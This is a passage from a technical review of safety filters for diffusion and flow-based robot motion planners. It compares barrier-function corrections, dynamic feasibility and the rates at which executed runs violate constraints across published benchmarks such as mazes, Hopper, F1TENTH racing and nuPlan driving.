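In these tasks, the action is an acceleration and the barrier $h$ depends on position, which is the case that calls for a high-order barrier. In discrete time, such a barrier limits the speed of approach first and then limits how fast that speed limit may tighten. With two constants $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ between 0 and 1, Jang and colleagues define

$$\psi_k = h(p_{k+1}) - (1-\gamma_1)\,h(p_k)$$

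and require

$$\psi_{k+1} \ge (1-\gamma_2)\,\psi_k$$

If $h(p_k) \ge 0$ and $\psi_k \ge 0$, then $h(p_{k+1}) \ge (1-\gamma_1)h(p_k) \ge 0$, and the second condition gives $\psi_{k+1} \ge 0$. The same reasoning applies at the next step, so the system stays safe as long as the filter finds an allowed action. The robot must also start with $\psi_0 \ge 0$, so it cannot begin by moving too fast toward an obstacle.

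Take a cart at distance $d$ from a wall that approaches at $v$ metres per step, with $h = d$. For illustration, use the maze experiments' constants, $\gamma_1 = 0.15$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.08$. The condition $\psi_k \ge 0$ becomes $v \le 0.15\,d$, so the cart may cover at most 15 percent of the remaining distance in one step. If the cart can lower its speed by $a$ per step, the second condition becomes

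$$a \ge 0.23\,v - 0.012\,d$$

At a distance of 1 m and a speed of 0.05 m per step, the right-hand side is slightly negative, so the cart does not have to brake. At 0.1 m per step, it must slow down by at least 0.011.

If the barrier already contains velocity, one condition is enough. For Hopper, Jang and colleagues use

$$h = 1.5 - z - 0.08\,\dot z - 0.01$$

where $z$ is the torso's height in metres and $\dot z$ its vertical speed. A robot rising at 1 m/s must then keep its torso below 1.41 m, although the ceiling is at 1.5 m. The action changes $\dot z$ directly, so it affects $h$ within one step.

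### Why the number of corrections falls

A planner that corrects all $H$ states of a plan at each of $K$ denoising steps makes $H \times K$ corrections, or roughly 98,000 on the Large maze. SafeStreamingFlow corrects each state once, when it generates it, so it needs at most 384 corrections for the whole trajectory. The controller's own action often satisfied the condition already, so the filter solved its optimization problem at only 11 percent of the closed-loop steps.

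The difference grows if the robot replans after every action, because a planner that generates whole trajectories then repeats all $H \times K$ corrections for each action, while SafeStreamingFlow makes one. The advantage would be smaller if SafeDiffuser corrected only the last ten denoising steps, which its own tests show is enough and which would reduce its count to 3,840. Correction time in the Large maze also fell by a factor of only about 5.4, although the number of corrections fell by a factor of 256, because the other planners solve many small programs in parallel.

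### When the filter finds no permitted action

The theorem behind SafeStreamingFlow assumes that the filter finds an allowed action at every step. Control theorists use the term recursive feasibility for the property that a solution at one step guarantees a solution at the next. Jang and colleagues do not prove this property for their barriers, and they report failures on the Large maze. There, the solver found no solution at 0.125 percent of the closed-loop steps, about one step in every two runs on average, and a few runs entered the forbidden region. The solver never failed in the smaller mazes, on Hopper or in a simulated warehouse.

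The constants in the barrier can cause this failure even when the robot could still stop. Suppose the cart above is 1 m from the wall, moves at 0.1 m per step and can slow down by at most 0.008 per step. It satisfies $v \le 0.15\,d$, and full braking would stop it within about 0.68 m. But the barrier condition requires it to slow down by 0.011 in the next step, so the filter has no permitted action. Smaller constants would make the cart start braking earlier, but also move more slowly near obstacles. The designer has to choose them in advance for every situation the robot might meet.

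The solver can also miss a safe action that exists. For a round obstacle, the permitted actions are those outside an ellipse, and this set is not convex. A solver that improves a starting guess may get stuck before it reaches a permitted action, as in the projection methods. Jang and colleagues use such a solver, so their failure count may include steps at which a safe action existed.

RAIL and PACS deal with this problem by storing a fallback motion that they have already checked, which the robot can use if the search for a new safe motion fails. A barrier filter does not store a fallback, so a designer who wants one must add a backup controller.

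A barrier also protects only against obstacles that someone has specified. In the racing experiments, the filter accounts for the round obstacles on the track but not the track walls, which the car avoids only because the demonstrations did. Jang and colleagues add that their solver handles quadratic barriers efficiently, which limits the obstacle shapes they can use.

Even a filter that always finds a permitted action may keep the robot safe without letting it finish its task. Zhang, Li and da Silva (2026), in *Latent Barrier Steering*, describe this problem for methods that make the smallest possible correction to a generated path. These corrections work well when the path is almost safe, but if a new obstacle blocks the whole route, the corrected path may end far from the goal, even though the planner could have generated a different, open route. A filter on the executed action, which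 considers only the next step or two, can have the same problem.

Their remedy changes the planner's choice of route before correcting the path. The planner takes a short code as input, and training arranges the codes so that nearby ones produce similar trajectories. The method computes the smallest clearance along the planned path and treats it as a barrier function of the code. A small quadratic program then moves the code towards a safer route, and an ordinary barrier correction removes any remaining violations. The proof that the code reaches a safe route in finite time assumes that some small change to any unsafe code would increase the clearance. An obstacle that blocks two neighbouring routes equally could break this assumption.

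## Do corrected plans remain dynamically feasible?

Researchers disagree about how well a sampler alone can close the gaps that a safety correction leaves between planned states. DPCC and SAD-Flower include a dynamics model in the correction, while SafeFlowMatcher relies on a network trained on feasible trajectories. Researchers can test both positions using only the generated plans, without running them on a robot.

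### A point that has to pass a disc

A point robot can move in any direction at up to 1 m/s, so with steps of 0.1 seconds, consecutive planned positions can be at most 0.1 m apart. The planner generates a straight path at full speed along the line $y = 0.1$, but the robot must now avoid a disc of radius 0.5 m centred at the origin. Projection moves each point inside the disc straight outwards to the edge.

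| Planned point | After projection | Distance from previous point |
|---|---|---|
| (−0.5, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.1) | – |
| (−0.4, 0.1) | (−0.485, 0.121) | 0.03 m |
| (−0.3, 0.1) | (−0.474, 0.158) | 0.04 m |
| (−0.2, 0.1) | (−0.447, 0.224) | 0.07 m |
| (−0.1, 0.1) | (−0.354, 0.354) | 0.16 m |
| (0, 0.1) | (0, 0.5) | 0.38 m |

The second half of the path mirrors the first. Every listed point is safe, but the largest gap between points is almost four times what the robot can cover in one step. The straight line across that gap also comes within 0.46 m of the disc's centre, so even a robot that could move that fast would cut 4 cm into the disc.

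Spacing the points more evenly would not make this plan feasible. The shortest route around the disc from (−0.5, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1) is about 1.38 m long and takes 14 steps, but the plan has only ten. A valid correction must also delay the rest of the motion, and a method that corrects each state separately cannot do that.

Researchers measure this kind of damage in two ways. The dynamic consistency error is the distance between the next planned point and where the planned action would take the robot. If the plan keeps its original action of 1 m/s to the right, the robot moves from (−0.354, 0.354) to (−0.254, 0.354), which is 0.29 m from the next planned point. The distance to the reachable set allows any permitted action, and the best one still leaves the robot 0.28 m from that point. The two measures are close here, but they differ widely when a plan's states are reachable but its actions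 are wrong.

### Seven planners on the same tasks

Huang and colleagues compared SAD-Flower with six other planners. Besides those already described, these included truncation, which clips generated trajectories to the constraints, and Decision Diffuser, which generates only states and infers the actions with a learned network.

Each cell in the table gives the mean errors for safety, action limits and consistency. The safety and action errors are the largest distances by which any planned state or action lies outside its allowed set. The consistency error is SAD-Flower's Lyapunov function $V$, half the sum of the squared gaps over the whole plan. The disc example has $V = 0.13$. No single gap in a plan can be longer than $\sqrt{2V}$, so a plan with $V = 0.01$ can still contain a gap of 0.14, and one with $V = 0.09$ can contain a gap of 0.42.

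| Planner | Maze2D Large | Maze2D Umaze | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 0.43 / 0.09 / 0.06 | 0.04 / 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.01 / 0.21 / 0.38 | 0.06 / 0.67 / 0.71 |
| Truncation | 0.10 / 0.11 / 0.06 | – | 0.05 / 0.18 / 0.41 | 0.06 / 0.62 / 0.72 |
| Classifier guidance | 0.27 / 0.12 / 0.44 | 0.51 / 0.10 / 0.68 | 0.07 / 0.26 / 0.79 | 0.02 / 0.72 / 0.83 |
| Flow matching | 0.37 / 0.13 / 0.02 | 0.11 / 0.09 / 0.01 | 0.11 / 0.17 / 0.23 | 0.40 / 0.15 / 0.44 |
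| SafeDiffuser | 0.00 / 0.09 / 0.09 | 0.87 / 0.14 / 0.10 | 0.05 / 0.18 / 0.36 | 0.09 / 0.58 / 0.79 |
| Decision Diffuser | 0.83 / 0.13 / 2.78 | 0.05 / 0.09 / 1.80 | 0.10 / 0.00 / 0.16 | 0.04 / 0.00 / 0.69 |
| SAD-Flower | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.04 |

In the Large maze, SafeDiffuser's planned states were all safe, but its actions exceeded their limit by 0.09. Plain Diffuser's actions exceeded it by the same amount, as expected, since SafeDiffuser corrects states and leaves the actions as the model generated them.

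How serious this violation is depends on the action limit, which the paper gives as ±0.1 in the main text and ±0.9 in an appendix. The measured errors, which range from 0.09 to 0.14 in the two mazes, fit ±0.9 better. The original limit was ±1, so a planner that used the full original range would exceed ±0.9 by 0.1 on one axis, or by 0.14 if it did so on both. If the limit was ±0.9, the actions were about a tenth too strong.

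SafeDiffuser's safety error was not always zero, averaging 0.87 in Umaze with a spread of 3.77. If the spread is a standard deviation, at least one run must have had an error of about 17, far more than the depth of any obstacle that would fit in this small maze. A numerical failure in a few runs seems a more likely cause than ordinary collisions.

SafeDiffuser also exceeded the height limit by an average of 0.05 on Hopper and 0.09 on Walker2d. Xiao and colleagues had measured no violation beyond rounding error on their versions of these tasks, and Yang and colleagues also found SafeDiffuser safe on both. When Huang and colleagues lowered Hopper's ceiling to 1.25, SafeDiffuser and truncation scored identically on all four measures, including reward. The SafeDiffuser baseline may therefore have done little more than clip the height.

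Most of the inconsistency in the walking robots' plans was present before any correction. On Hopper, SafeDiffuser had an inconsistency score of 0.36 and plain Diffuser had 0.38. In the mazes, SafeDiffuser scored higher than Diffuser (0.09 against 0.06, and 0.10 against 0.05), but the differences are within the spread between runs. Classifier guidance did more damage, raising the score in the Large maze from 0.06 to 0.44. These results show that correcting only the states for safety leaves existing mismatches in place, but they don't support a general claim that barrier corrections make feasible plans infeasible.

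SAD-Flower met the safety and action limits on every task. On Hopper and Walker2d, its plans were also much more consistent with the dynamics than the other planners' plans, although plain flow matching came close in the mazes. SAD-Flower's consistency condition brought no measurable gain in a simulated task where a robotic hand moves an object, with 39 state variables and 30 actions. SAD-Flower scored 0.06 for consistency and plain flow matching scored 0.07, but the spread of each score was at least about as large as the difference.

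Two other methods that use a dynamics model also produced consistent plans. On Hopper, three versions of DPCC scored 0.01, the same as SAD-Flower. The DPCC versions planned against a tightened torso-height ceiling of 1.5, but their plans still exceeded the actual ceiling of 1.6 by 0.01 to 0.02 on average. Some plans must therefore have exceeded the tightened ceiling by more than 0.1, which an exact projection would have prevented. In the Large maze, CoBL-Diffusion scored 0.00 because it computes the states from the actions. However, its actions exceeded their limit by 0.23 on average, and its reward was 0.15, against 1.42 for SAD-Flower in that comparison.

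### Removing the consistency condition

Huang and colleagues tested SAD-Flower without its Lyapunov condition, keeping only the barrier conditions for states and actions. They report that planned actions then failed to produce the planned states, safety violations appeared, and some points became trapped at obstacles. This supports their explanation that the Lyapunov condition prevents traps by linking neighbouring states. They illustrate the failures with a path that has large outliers but give no error values or trap rates.

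With 25 sampling steps, the finished paths had a slight jitter, and with about 100 steps they were almost exactly consistent. The safety and action limits held at every setting.

The consistency condition needs a dynamics model, so Huang and colleagues tested how much data the model requires. They trained it on progressively smaller parts of a Hopper dataset and kept the planner the same:

| Share of data | Safety error | Action error | Consistency error |
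|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the method tolerates moderate model errors. The safety results support this for models trained on as little as 1 percent of the data. The consistency scores are harder to interpret because $V$ contains the model. If Huang and colleagues computed the scores with the learned model, a low score shows only that the plan is consistent with that model, which may be wrong. This is a real concern because a model trained on one recording in ten thousand scored 0.04.

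The safety errors are also surprising, because a poor dynamics model should not make the planned states unsafe. The barrier conditions on those states do not use the model, apart from an error margin in the robust version. The violations may come from conflicts between the conditions or from a simulation of the planned actions.

In a separate maze test, Huang and colleagues added random noise to the model's predictions. The planner tolerated small amounts, but noise of 10 to 40 percent of a maze cell made the paths chatter and eventually break the constraints.

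### How far plans drift from reachable states

Bouvier and colleagues measured the distance to reachable states, so their results don't depend on whether the model generated the right actions. For each planned transition, they searched for the action that came closest to the planned next state:

$$\text{statewise error} = \min_{a \in \mathbb{A}} \|\tilde s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a)\|$$

They also computed a cumulative error, the distance between the planned sequence and a simulated one. For the simulated sequence, they started from the first state and repeatedly applied the best action, simulated the result and moved on to the next planned state. This procedure is greedy, like DDAT's basic projection, so the error may overstate how far the plan is from being feasible.

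The table compares plans with and without DDAT's projection onto the approximate reachable set, for 100 trajectories per model. The Hopper models generate only states, and the others generate states and actions. The projected quadcopter model was also trained with projections.

| Robot | Statewise, no projection | Statewise, projected | Cumulative, no projection | Cumulative, projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
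| Hopper | 0.11 | 0.0085 | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| Walker2d | 0.31 | 0.0005 | 3.9 | 0.35 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.28 | 0.0048 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Quadcopter | 0.32 | 0.000001 | 1.5 | 0.00002 |

Even without a safety constraint, the unprojected plans contained transitions that no allowed action could produce. This answers the objection to Huang and colleagues' consistency results that better actions might reach the planned states, since for these robots they often could not.

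The statewise error fell at least thirteenfold on every robot, consistent with the paper's description of the reduction as "orders of magnitude on all robots". But the cumulative error only halved for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. Small errors in its movements grow quickly, so a plan can be nearly feasible at every step and still end far from where the robot would end up. Projected plans were almost exactly feasible for the quadcopter, which has no ground contacts to make its reachable sets non-convex.

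DDAT's versions that simulate the predicted actions have no error on either measure, by construction. Whether their plans are any good is another matter. Bouvier and colleagues ran the planned actions from 100 initial states without feedback and measured how long the robot lasted before falling or breaking another constraint, as a percentage of the full horizon:

| Robot | No projection | Projection onto reachable set | Simulated actions | Simulated and adjusted actions |
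|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 50% | 67% | 13% | 72% |
| Walker2d | 58% | 84% | 82% | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 87% | 94% | 97% | 100% |
| Quadcopter | 65% | 66% | 76% | 87% |

On Hopper, simulating the predicted actions gave exactly feasible plans, but the robot usually fell early, and the plans lasted a quarter as long as the unprojected ones. Adjusting each action to bring the robot closer to the predicted state raised survival to 72 percent, so the predicted states contained useful information that the actions lacked. The best Hopper result, 88 percent, came from a model that generated only states, and its projected plans still had small feasibility errors.

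The timing of the projection had a similar effect. When Bouvier and colleagues projected from the first denoising step, survival on Hopper was 27 percent, compared with 65 percent when they phased the projections in at low noise and 63 percent when they projected only at the end. On a task where a quadcopter had to weave between two obstacles, none of the plans passed them when projection began at the first step, compared with about 80 percent with either later schedule. The distance from reachable states was similar in all three cases, so a feasibility check would miss the harm from early projection.

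On a real four-legged robot, the Unitree GO2, DDAT completed a three-metre walk inside a narrow corridor in 23 of 30 trials, while the same kind of model without projection completed 10. The robot followed ten-second plans without correcting them. Each group of 30 trials repeated three generated trajectories ten times each, so the experiment compares only six plans. In simulation, both models kept the GO2 upright for the full horizon and earned similar rewards.

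### The case for letting the sampler repair the plan

The demonstrations all obeyed the robot's dynamics, so a well-trained network should pull a distorted plan back towards feasible motion. The maze results give this some support. Without a dynamics model, plain flow matching scored 0.02 and 0.01 on consistency, about as well as SAD-Flower. But the robot there is a point mass, whose motion is easy to learn. The same method did worse on Hopper and Walker2d, scoring 0.23 and 0.44.

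Those plans had no safety correction to recover from. Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence for repair after a correction. With two added obstacles in the Large maze, they measured how often paths contained a jump and the average acceleration along them, over 100 runs per planner:

| Planner | Runs with a jump | Average acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Diffuser, no barrier | 0% | 87 ± 4 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 100% | 423 ± 87 |
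| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 72% | 398 ± 1,061 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 69% | 125 ± 34 |
| Same flow model as SafeFlowMatcher, no barrier | 0% | 88 ± 1 |
| SafeFlowMatcher, no slack | 2% | 108 ± 167 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 92 ± 1 |

The barrier raised the average acceleration of SafeFlowMatcher's paths by only 4 percent, while the robust version of SafeDiffuser produced paths with almost five times the acceleration of plain Diffuser's. If SafeFlowMatcher's uncorrected paths are feasible, its corrected ones probably are too.

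Neither measure directly tests dynamic feasibility. Yang and colleagues do not compare the accelerations with what the robot's motors can produce, and they choose the length that counts as a jump themselves. Average acceleration can also hide a single bad step. A time-varying SafeDiffuser with a different sampler averaged only 27, yet 65 percent of its paths contained a jump.

The repair also weakens as sampling proceeds, because SafeFlowMatcher's factor $1-t$ shrinks the learned flow while the barrier condition stays in force. The model therefore has little chance to close a gap that the barrier opens in the last steps. For the same problem, the 2023 preprint of *SafeDiffuser* suggests adding extra steps after the normal denoising run, with the diffusion time held at zero. The relaxed barrier becomes a hard constraint only in those steps, so the model can keep adjusting the plan while the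 constraint is fully active.

In the Avoiding task, by contrast, the network did not repair the plans that Römer and colleagues projected without accounting for the dynamics. Their robot executes the planned actions, whereas Yang and colleagues plan only states and use a separate controller to follow them, so they need only a smooth path. This explains part of the disagreement, since a sampler may repair a path's shape without repairing the actions.

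*Denoising as Projection* (2026) shows, in a system simple enough to check exactly, that guidance can bring a plan close to its target without making it dynamically feasible. The system is a double integrator, a point whose action is its acceleration, and the sampler has to follow a reference curve of 40 to 80 steps. Guidance towards the curve quickly reduced the tracking error, but the plan still violated the dynamics by a large margin throughout 1,000 denoising steps, and the planned actions did not move the point along the planned path. A version that enforced the dynamics as a constraint brought the violation close to zero and tracked the curve almost as well as possible. The task contained no obstacle, so the result concerns guidance in general.

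Stronger corrections make a plan's dynamics harder to repair. *Graph-Guided Safe Diffuser* (2026) argues that a large safety gradient can overpower the learned denoising step and push the sample away from the training data. The plan may then avoid the nearby obstacle but still require impossible motion. Enforcing the dynamics does not remove this risk if it is done too early in denoising. In the Avoiding task, *Joint Model-based Model-free Diffusion for Planning with Constraints* found that dynamics-aware projections forced noisy early samples to resemble realistic trajectories, which degraded the later denoising steps and left the plans less smooth.

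A planner can also lose feasibility when it chooses among finished plans. Many planners generate a batch of plans and execute the one with the highest predicted reward. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) calls the result a "feasibility gap", because the score measures long-term value and not whether the robot can carry out the first transition. A plan may score highest because of an impossible first step, and under receding-horizon execution the robot attempts only that step.

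## How often do safe plans become unsafe when executed?

In published tests, the share of runs that broke a constraint despite a safe plan ranged from 0 to 99 percent. The rate depended mainly on whether the planned actions matched the corrected states and on the plan's safety margin. It fell when the robot measured its state more often.

### A hopping robot under a ceiling

Jang and colleagues report the safety of both plans and their execution for the same runs. In their Hopper test, the robot's torso had to stay below 1.5 m for up to 1,000 control steps, or eight seconds. They counted a planner's plans as safe only if every planned state in all 100 runs met the constraint, and they counted a run as a violation if the torso rose above 1.5 m at any step.

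| Planner | All plans safe | Runs with a violation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | – | not reported | 71.2 |
| Classifier guidance | no | 80% | 17.4 |
| SafeDiffuser | yes | 85% | 16.6 |
| SafeFM (flow matching with a barrier) | yes | 60% | 25.6 |
| SafeFlowMatcher | yes | 99% | 13.5 |
| SafeStreamingFlow without its filter | – | not reported | 57.4 |
| SafeStreamingFlow | yes | 0% | 51.4 |

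The paper's text gives a range of 46 to 85 percent for the barrier planners, which contradicts its table. The table is probably more reliable because it lists each planner separately.

Yang and colleagues had presented SafeFlowMatcher as a planner with "certified safety". All three also worked on SafeStreamingFlow, so they measured the 99 percent on their own method.

A violation rate per run is a strict measure when runs are long, because a single bad step fails the whole run. If violations were independent from step to step, one bad step in about 500 would make 85 percent of runs fail. A planner can therefore keep the robot below the ceiling almost all the time and still fail most runs.

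Jang and colleagues attribute the failures to the robot's dynamics. Hopper has fewer motors than degrees of freedom, and it pushes off the ground, so small landing errors change the next jump. Another likely cause is that the barrier planners lower the planned torso height without changing the planned motor torques. If the robot applies those torques, it jumps as high as before. The earlier Hopper test from Constrained Diffusers supports this explanation because SafeDiffuser cut executed violations by almost 90 percent when a separate network computed the actions from the corrected states.

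SafeStreamingFlow's filter solved its optimization problem at only 0.42 percent of the steps, about four times in a full run. However, the filter calculated the effect of each action with the same simulator that ran the test, so it had almost no model error. Jang and colleagues give no violation rate for the unfiltered version, so it isn't clear how many violations those few corrections prevented.

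### Corrected states with unchanged actions

The Avoiding experiments with DPCC show more directly what happens when a correction changes the states but not the actions. For each method, Römer and colleagues ran five trained models with ten random seeds on each of three layouts, for a total of 150 runs. The robot replanned after every action. Tightening refers to DPCC's margin of 0.025.

| Method | Tightening | Reached the goal | Reached it without a violation | Steps in violation per run |
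|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | – | 100% | 7% | 17.8 |
| Guidance | no | 99% | 9% | 17.3 |
| Guidance | yes | 96% | 13% | 17.4 |
| Projection without dynamics | no | 99% | 7% | 17.8 |
| Projection without dynamics | yes | 99% | 7% | 18.0 |
| Projection with dynamics, at the end only | no | 95% | 32% | 8.2 |
| Projection with dynamics, at the end only | yes | 100% | 96% | 0.1 |
| DPCC | no | 96% | 49% | 6.0 |
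| DPCC | yes | 100% | 98% | 0.0 |

Projection without dynamics performed almost exactly like plain Diffuser, with the same average time to reach the goal (76.7 steps). Römer and colleagues attribute the failure to lost dynamic feasibility, which the network did not restore. This explains the failure but not the close match, since a plan that the robot cannot follow might also have made it move differently from plain Diffuser.

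A more specific explanation, which the experiments did not test, is that the projection hardly changed the one action the robot executed. The planner fixes the first state at the measured state. The action limits are the smallest box containing every demonstrated action, so the projection would rarely have to change an action. It could then affect the first action only indirectly, if the network adjusted that action to fit the later states that the projection had moved. The matching results suggest that the network adjusted it little. This would also explain why tightening made no difference, since it only moves the planned states further.

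The same kind of projection worked better in the earlier workshop planner by Römer, Brunke and colleagues. That planner's network may have learned a closer link between states and actions from its much larger and more varied dataset, but no experiment compares the two cases.

Sayar and colleagues later tested projection without dynamics on a simulated robot arm. With static obstacles, the arm never reached the goal without breaking a constraint.

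### Tracking error and the size of the margin

The untightened version of DPCC isolates the effect of model error fairly well, because its projection keeps every plan within the true safe set and consistent with the model if the solver succeeds. Still, 96 percent of runs reached the goal but only 49 percent did so without a violation, so about half the runs entered a forbidden zone on the way. Projected plans tend to touch the edge of a zone, so even a tiny error can cause a violation.

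A margin of 0.025 removed nearly all of these violations, and adding it mattered more than whether the planner projected at every denoising step or only once. The margin helped little with guidance, however. Römer and colleagues found that guidance often left part of the plan inside the zone or pushed it so far out that the robot took longer to reach the goal.

Only 1.0, 0 and 2.1 percent of the demonstrations satisfied the tightened constraints in the three layouts, so DPCC could not have reached 98 percent by imitating safe demonstrations.

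In the tightened DPCC runs, the robot always reached the goal, so the missing 2 percent, about three runs, must have included violations, which DPCC's theorem rules out. The estimated error bound may have been too small for these runs, or the solver may have returned an unsafe plan.

#### A deliberately wrong model

Römer and colleagues also gave DPCC a wrong value for the time between control steps, so that its model predicted movements that were too short or too long.

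| Assumed time step ÷ true time step | Reached the goal without a violation | Average steps to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86% | 86 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 73 |
| 1 | 98% | 69 |
| 2 | 95% | 77 |
| 4 | 77% | 152 |

When the assumed time step was four times too long, the robot covered only a quarter of the planned distance at each step. It took more than twice as long, and 12 percent of runs did not reach the goal. Using this inaccurate model still gave far better results than using no model. The test is fairly mild because the error changes the length of each movement but not its direction, and the robot replans after every step. An error that pushes the robot sideways, such as a tyre slipping in a bend, could do more harm.

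#### A race car that strays further than its margin

In the F1TENTH racing tests by Jang and colleagues, the car followed one plan for the whole run. SafeStreamingFlow's filter therefore acted on simulated states during planning and could not react to the car's measured position. Every planner in the table except Diffuser, flow matching and the unfiltered streaming planner produced plans that cleared the obstacles in every run.

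| Planner | Budapest: reached the goal | Budapest: violations | Catalunya: reached the goal | Catalunya: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 79% | 80% | 69% | 1% |
| Classifier guidance | 86% | 86% | 59% | 0% |
| SafeDiffuser | 79% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Flow matching | 47% | 30% | 68% | 29% |
| SafeFM | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| SafeStreamingFlow without its filter | 77% | 97% | 99% | 0% |
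| SafeStreamingFlow | 77% | 20% | 99% | 0% |

The text also differs from two tables on how often Diffuser reached the goal on Budapest, giving 88 percent of runs instead of 79 percent.

On the Budapest track, the car strayed from SafeStreamingFlow's plans by more than the plans' clearance from the obstacle, so a larger margin would probably have prevented many of the violations. Four of the 77 runs that reached the goal included a violation, and the other 16 violations occurred among the 23 runs that failed. On both tracks, Jang and colleagues left out one term of the filter's barrier condition because it became very large at racing speed, so the usual guarantee does not cover these runs.

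SafeDiffuser's corrections made no measurable difference on Budapest, possibly because they moved the few unsafe waypoints only as far as the obstacle's edge, too small a change to help a car that strays by several centimetres.

Some of the zeros in the table are misleading. SafeFM's plans on Budapest, and those of all three barrier planners on Catalunya, had waypoints scattered across the map instead of following the track. A car following such a plan may never have come near the obstacle. Catalunya is also a weak test of safety, because the unfiltered streaming planner had no violations there either.

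### Violations between planned points

In the racing tests, the gaps between waypoints were wide enough to hide a violation. The Budapest track is 402 m long and the plan has 696 steps of 0.1 seconds. If the plan covers one lap, the waypoints are about 0.58 m apart. Suppose that the car passes a round obstacle with a radius of 0.5 m, and that the two nearest waypoints each leave a clearance of 6 cm. Halfway between them, a car driving straight would be

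$$\sqrt{0.56^2 - 0.29^2} \approx 0.48 \text{ m}$$

from the obstacle's centre, or 2 cm inside the obstacle. None of the experiments with these planners measures how many violations occur this way.

Local traps are a more extreme case, because a controller that tries to close the gap may drive the robot straight through the obstacle. This could explain some of the maze results of Jang and colleagues, who found such jumps in the plans of the barrier methods. They report how often each planner reached the goal and how often it did so without a violation. Together, these rates give the share of successful runs that entered a forbidden region:

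| Planner | Umaze | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffuser | 34% | 51% | 66% |
| SafeDiffuser | 29% | 47% | 81% |
| Flow matching | 45% | 63% | 60% |
| SafeFM | 19% | 51% | 65% |
| SafeFlowMatcher without its barrier | 37% | 76% | 58% |
| SafeFlowMatcher | 32% | 72% | 65% |
| SafeStreamingFlow, following one plan | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| SafeStreamingFlow, using measured states | 0% | 0% | 0% |

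In the Large maze, the barrier planners did no better than the same planners without barriers. A thin safety margin is unlikely to fully explain this, because the planners' filters enlarged each obstacle's radius by about 5 percent, while the radius used to count violations was only about 0.5 percent larger than the obstacle's.

### Steps without new measurements

The last two rows of the maze table differ only in whether SafeStreamingFlow used simulated or measured states. In the Large maze, the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation rose from 76 percent with simulated states to 88 percent with measured states.

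The zeros in the last row cover only successful runs. Jang and colleagues also trained three models for the Large maze and ran each 100 times with measured states. On average, 3 percent of the runs violated a constraint, and all of these apparently missed the goal.

In a simulated warehouse, a small wheeled robot used a simple tracking controller to follow planned paths around two circular no-go zones, each with a radius of 1.5 m. The planners with barriers produced safe plans, but the robot still entered a zone in 19 percent of runs with SafeDiffuser, compared with 25 percent with Diffuser, which has no barrier. The rates were 19 percent with SafeFM and 18 percent with plain flow matching, and 11 percent with SafeFlowMatcher and 13 percent without its barrier. With 100 runs per planner, chance could explain the difference within each pair.

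SafeStreamingFlow's violation rate was 7 percent when it followed one plan and 1 percent when it used measured states. The one remaining violation happened after the 25.6-second plan had ended, while the controller was still pulling the robot towards its goal. In 51 percent of the runs, the robot reached the goal safely. RRT*, a classical search method that works from a map, had no violations and reached the goal safely in 56 percent of its runs.

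DPCC replans from the measured state after every action, and its best version violated a constraint in about 2 percent of runs. A planner that corrects the whole plan can therefore also keep a robot safe if it accounts for the robot's dynamics, leaves a margin and replans often. Jang and colleagues did not test this combination, since their comparison omits both DPCC and SAD-Flower, the dynamically consistent planner of Huang and colleagues.

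### Other vehicles and moving obstacles

When obstacles move, a safe plan can also fail because the planner mispredicted their motion. The clearest evidence comes from *PC-Diffuser*, which first tested a diffusion planner without a safety filter on nuPlan, a driving benchmark that simulates recorded traffic scenes. In the simulation, other cars adjust their speed by a simple car-following rule. *PC-Diffuser* then selected all 68 scenes in which the planner collided, about 7 percent of a set covering 14 scene types.

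| Method | Collision rate | Composite score |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered planner | 100% | 0.00 |
| Classifier guidance | 74% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, robust | 81% | 0.10 |
| SafeDiffuser, relaxed | 79% | 0.15 |
| SafeDiffuser, time-varying | 89% | 0.07 |
| Predictive controller with barrier constraints | 79% | 0.10 |
| PC-Diffuser | 10% | 0.59 |
| PC-Diffuser, filter after the last denoising step only | 17% | 0.47 |
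| PC-Diffuser, filter considers every neighbour | 12% | 0.47 |
| PC-Diffuser, no vehicle model | 21% | 0.30 |

Of the three changes, removing the vehicle model hurt performance most, doubling the collision rate. That version still kept the car on its planned path, and it collided far less often than any rival method. In these scenes, staying on the path seems to have mattered even more than obeying the vehicle's dynamics.

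The table includes only scenes in which the unfiltered planner collided, so that planner's collision rate is 100 percent. This selection exaggerates the benefit of every method. If the planner's plans vary from run to run, it would probably avoid some of these collisions on a second attempt without any filter. The selection also leaves out scenes in which the filter might cause a new collision. The scores on complete test sets are therefore more informative. PC-Diffuser raised the score from 0.83 to 0.88 on the full set of scenes and from 0.69 to 0.78 on a harder set of 280.

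The baseline in this comparison seems fair. In *ExecDiffuser*, Pei, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained the same unfiltered planner five times, and it averaged 82.4 and 69.2 out of 100 on the two sets.

According to *PC-Diffuser*, the remaining 10 percent of collisions occur because the simulated cars sometimes crowd around the vehicle until it cannot escape. The table does not show how many collisions were unavoidable for this reason. Human drivers would also react differently from the car-following rule.

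Sayar and colleagues tested D-SafeMPC, which combines guidance with a predictive controller, against moving obstacles whose future paths it was given. They used the Avoiding demonstrations and a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal without breaking any constraint.

| Planner | Static obstacles | Moving, scene 1 | Moving, scene 2 | Moving, scene 3 |
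|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-SafeMPC | 80 | 100 | 87.5 | 92.5 |
| DPCC, plan changed least, no tightening | 90 | 75 | 45 | 42.5 |
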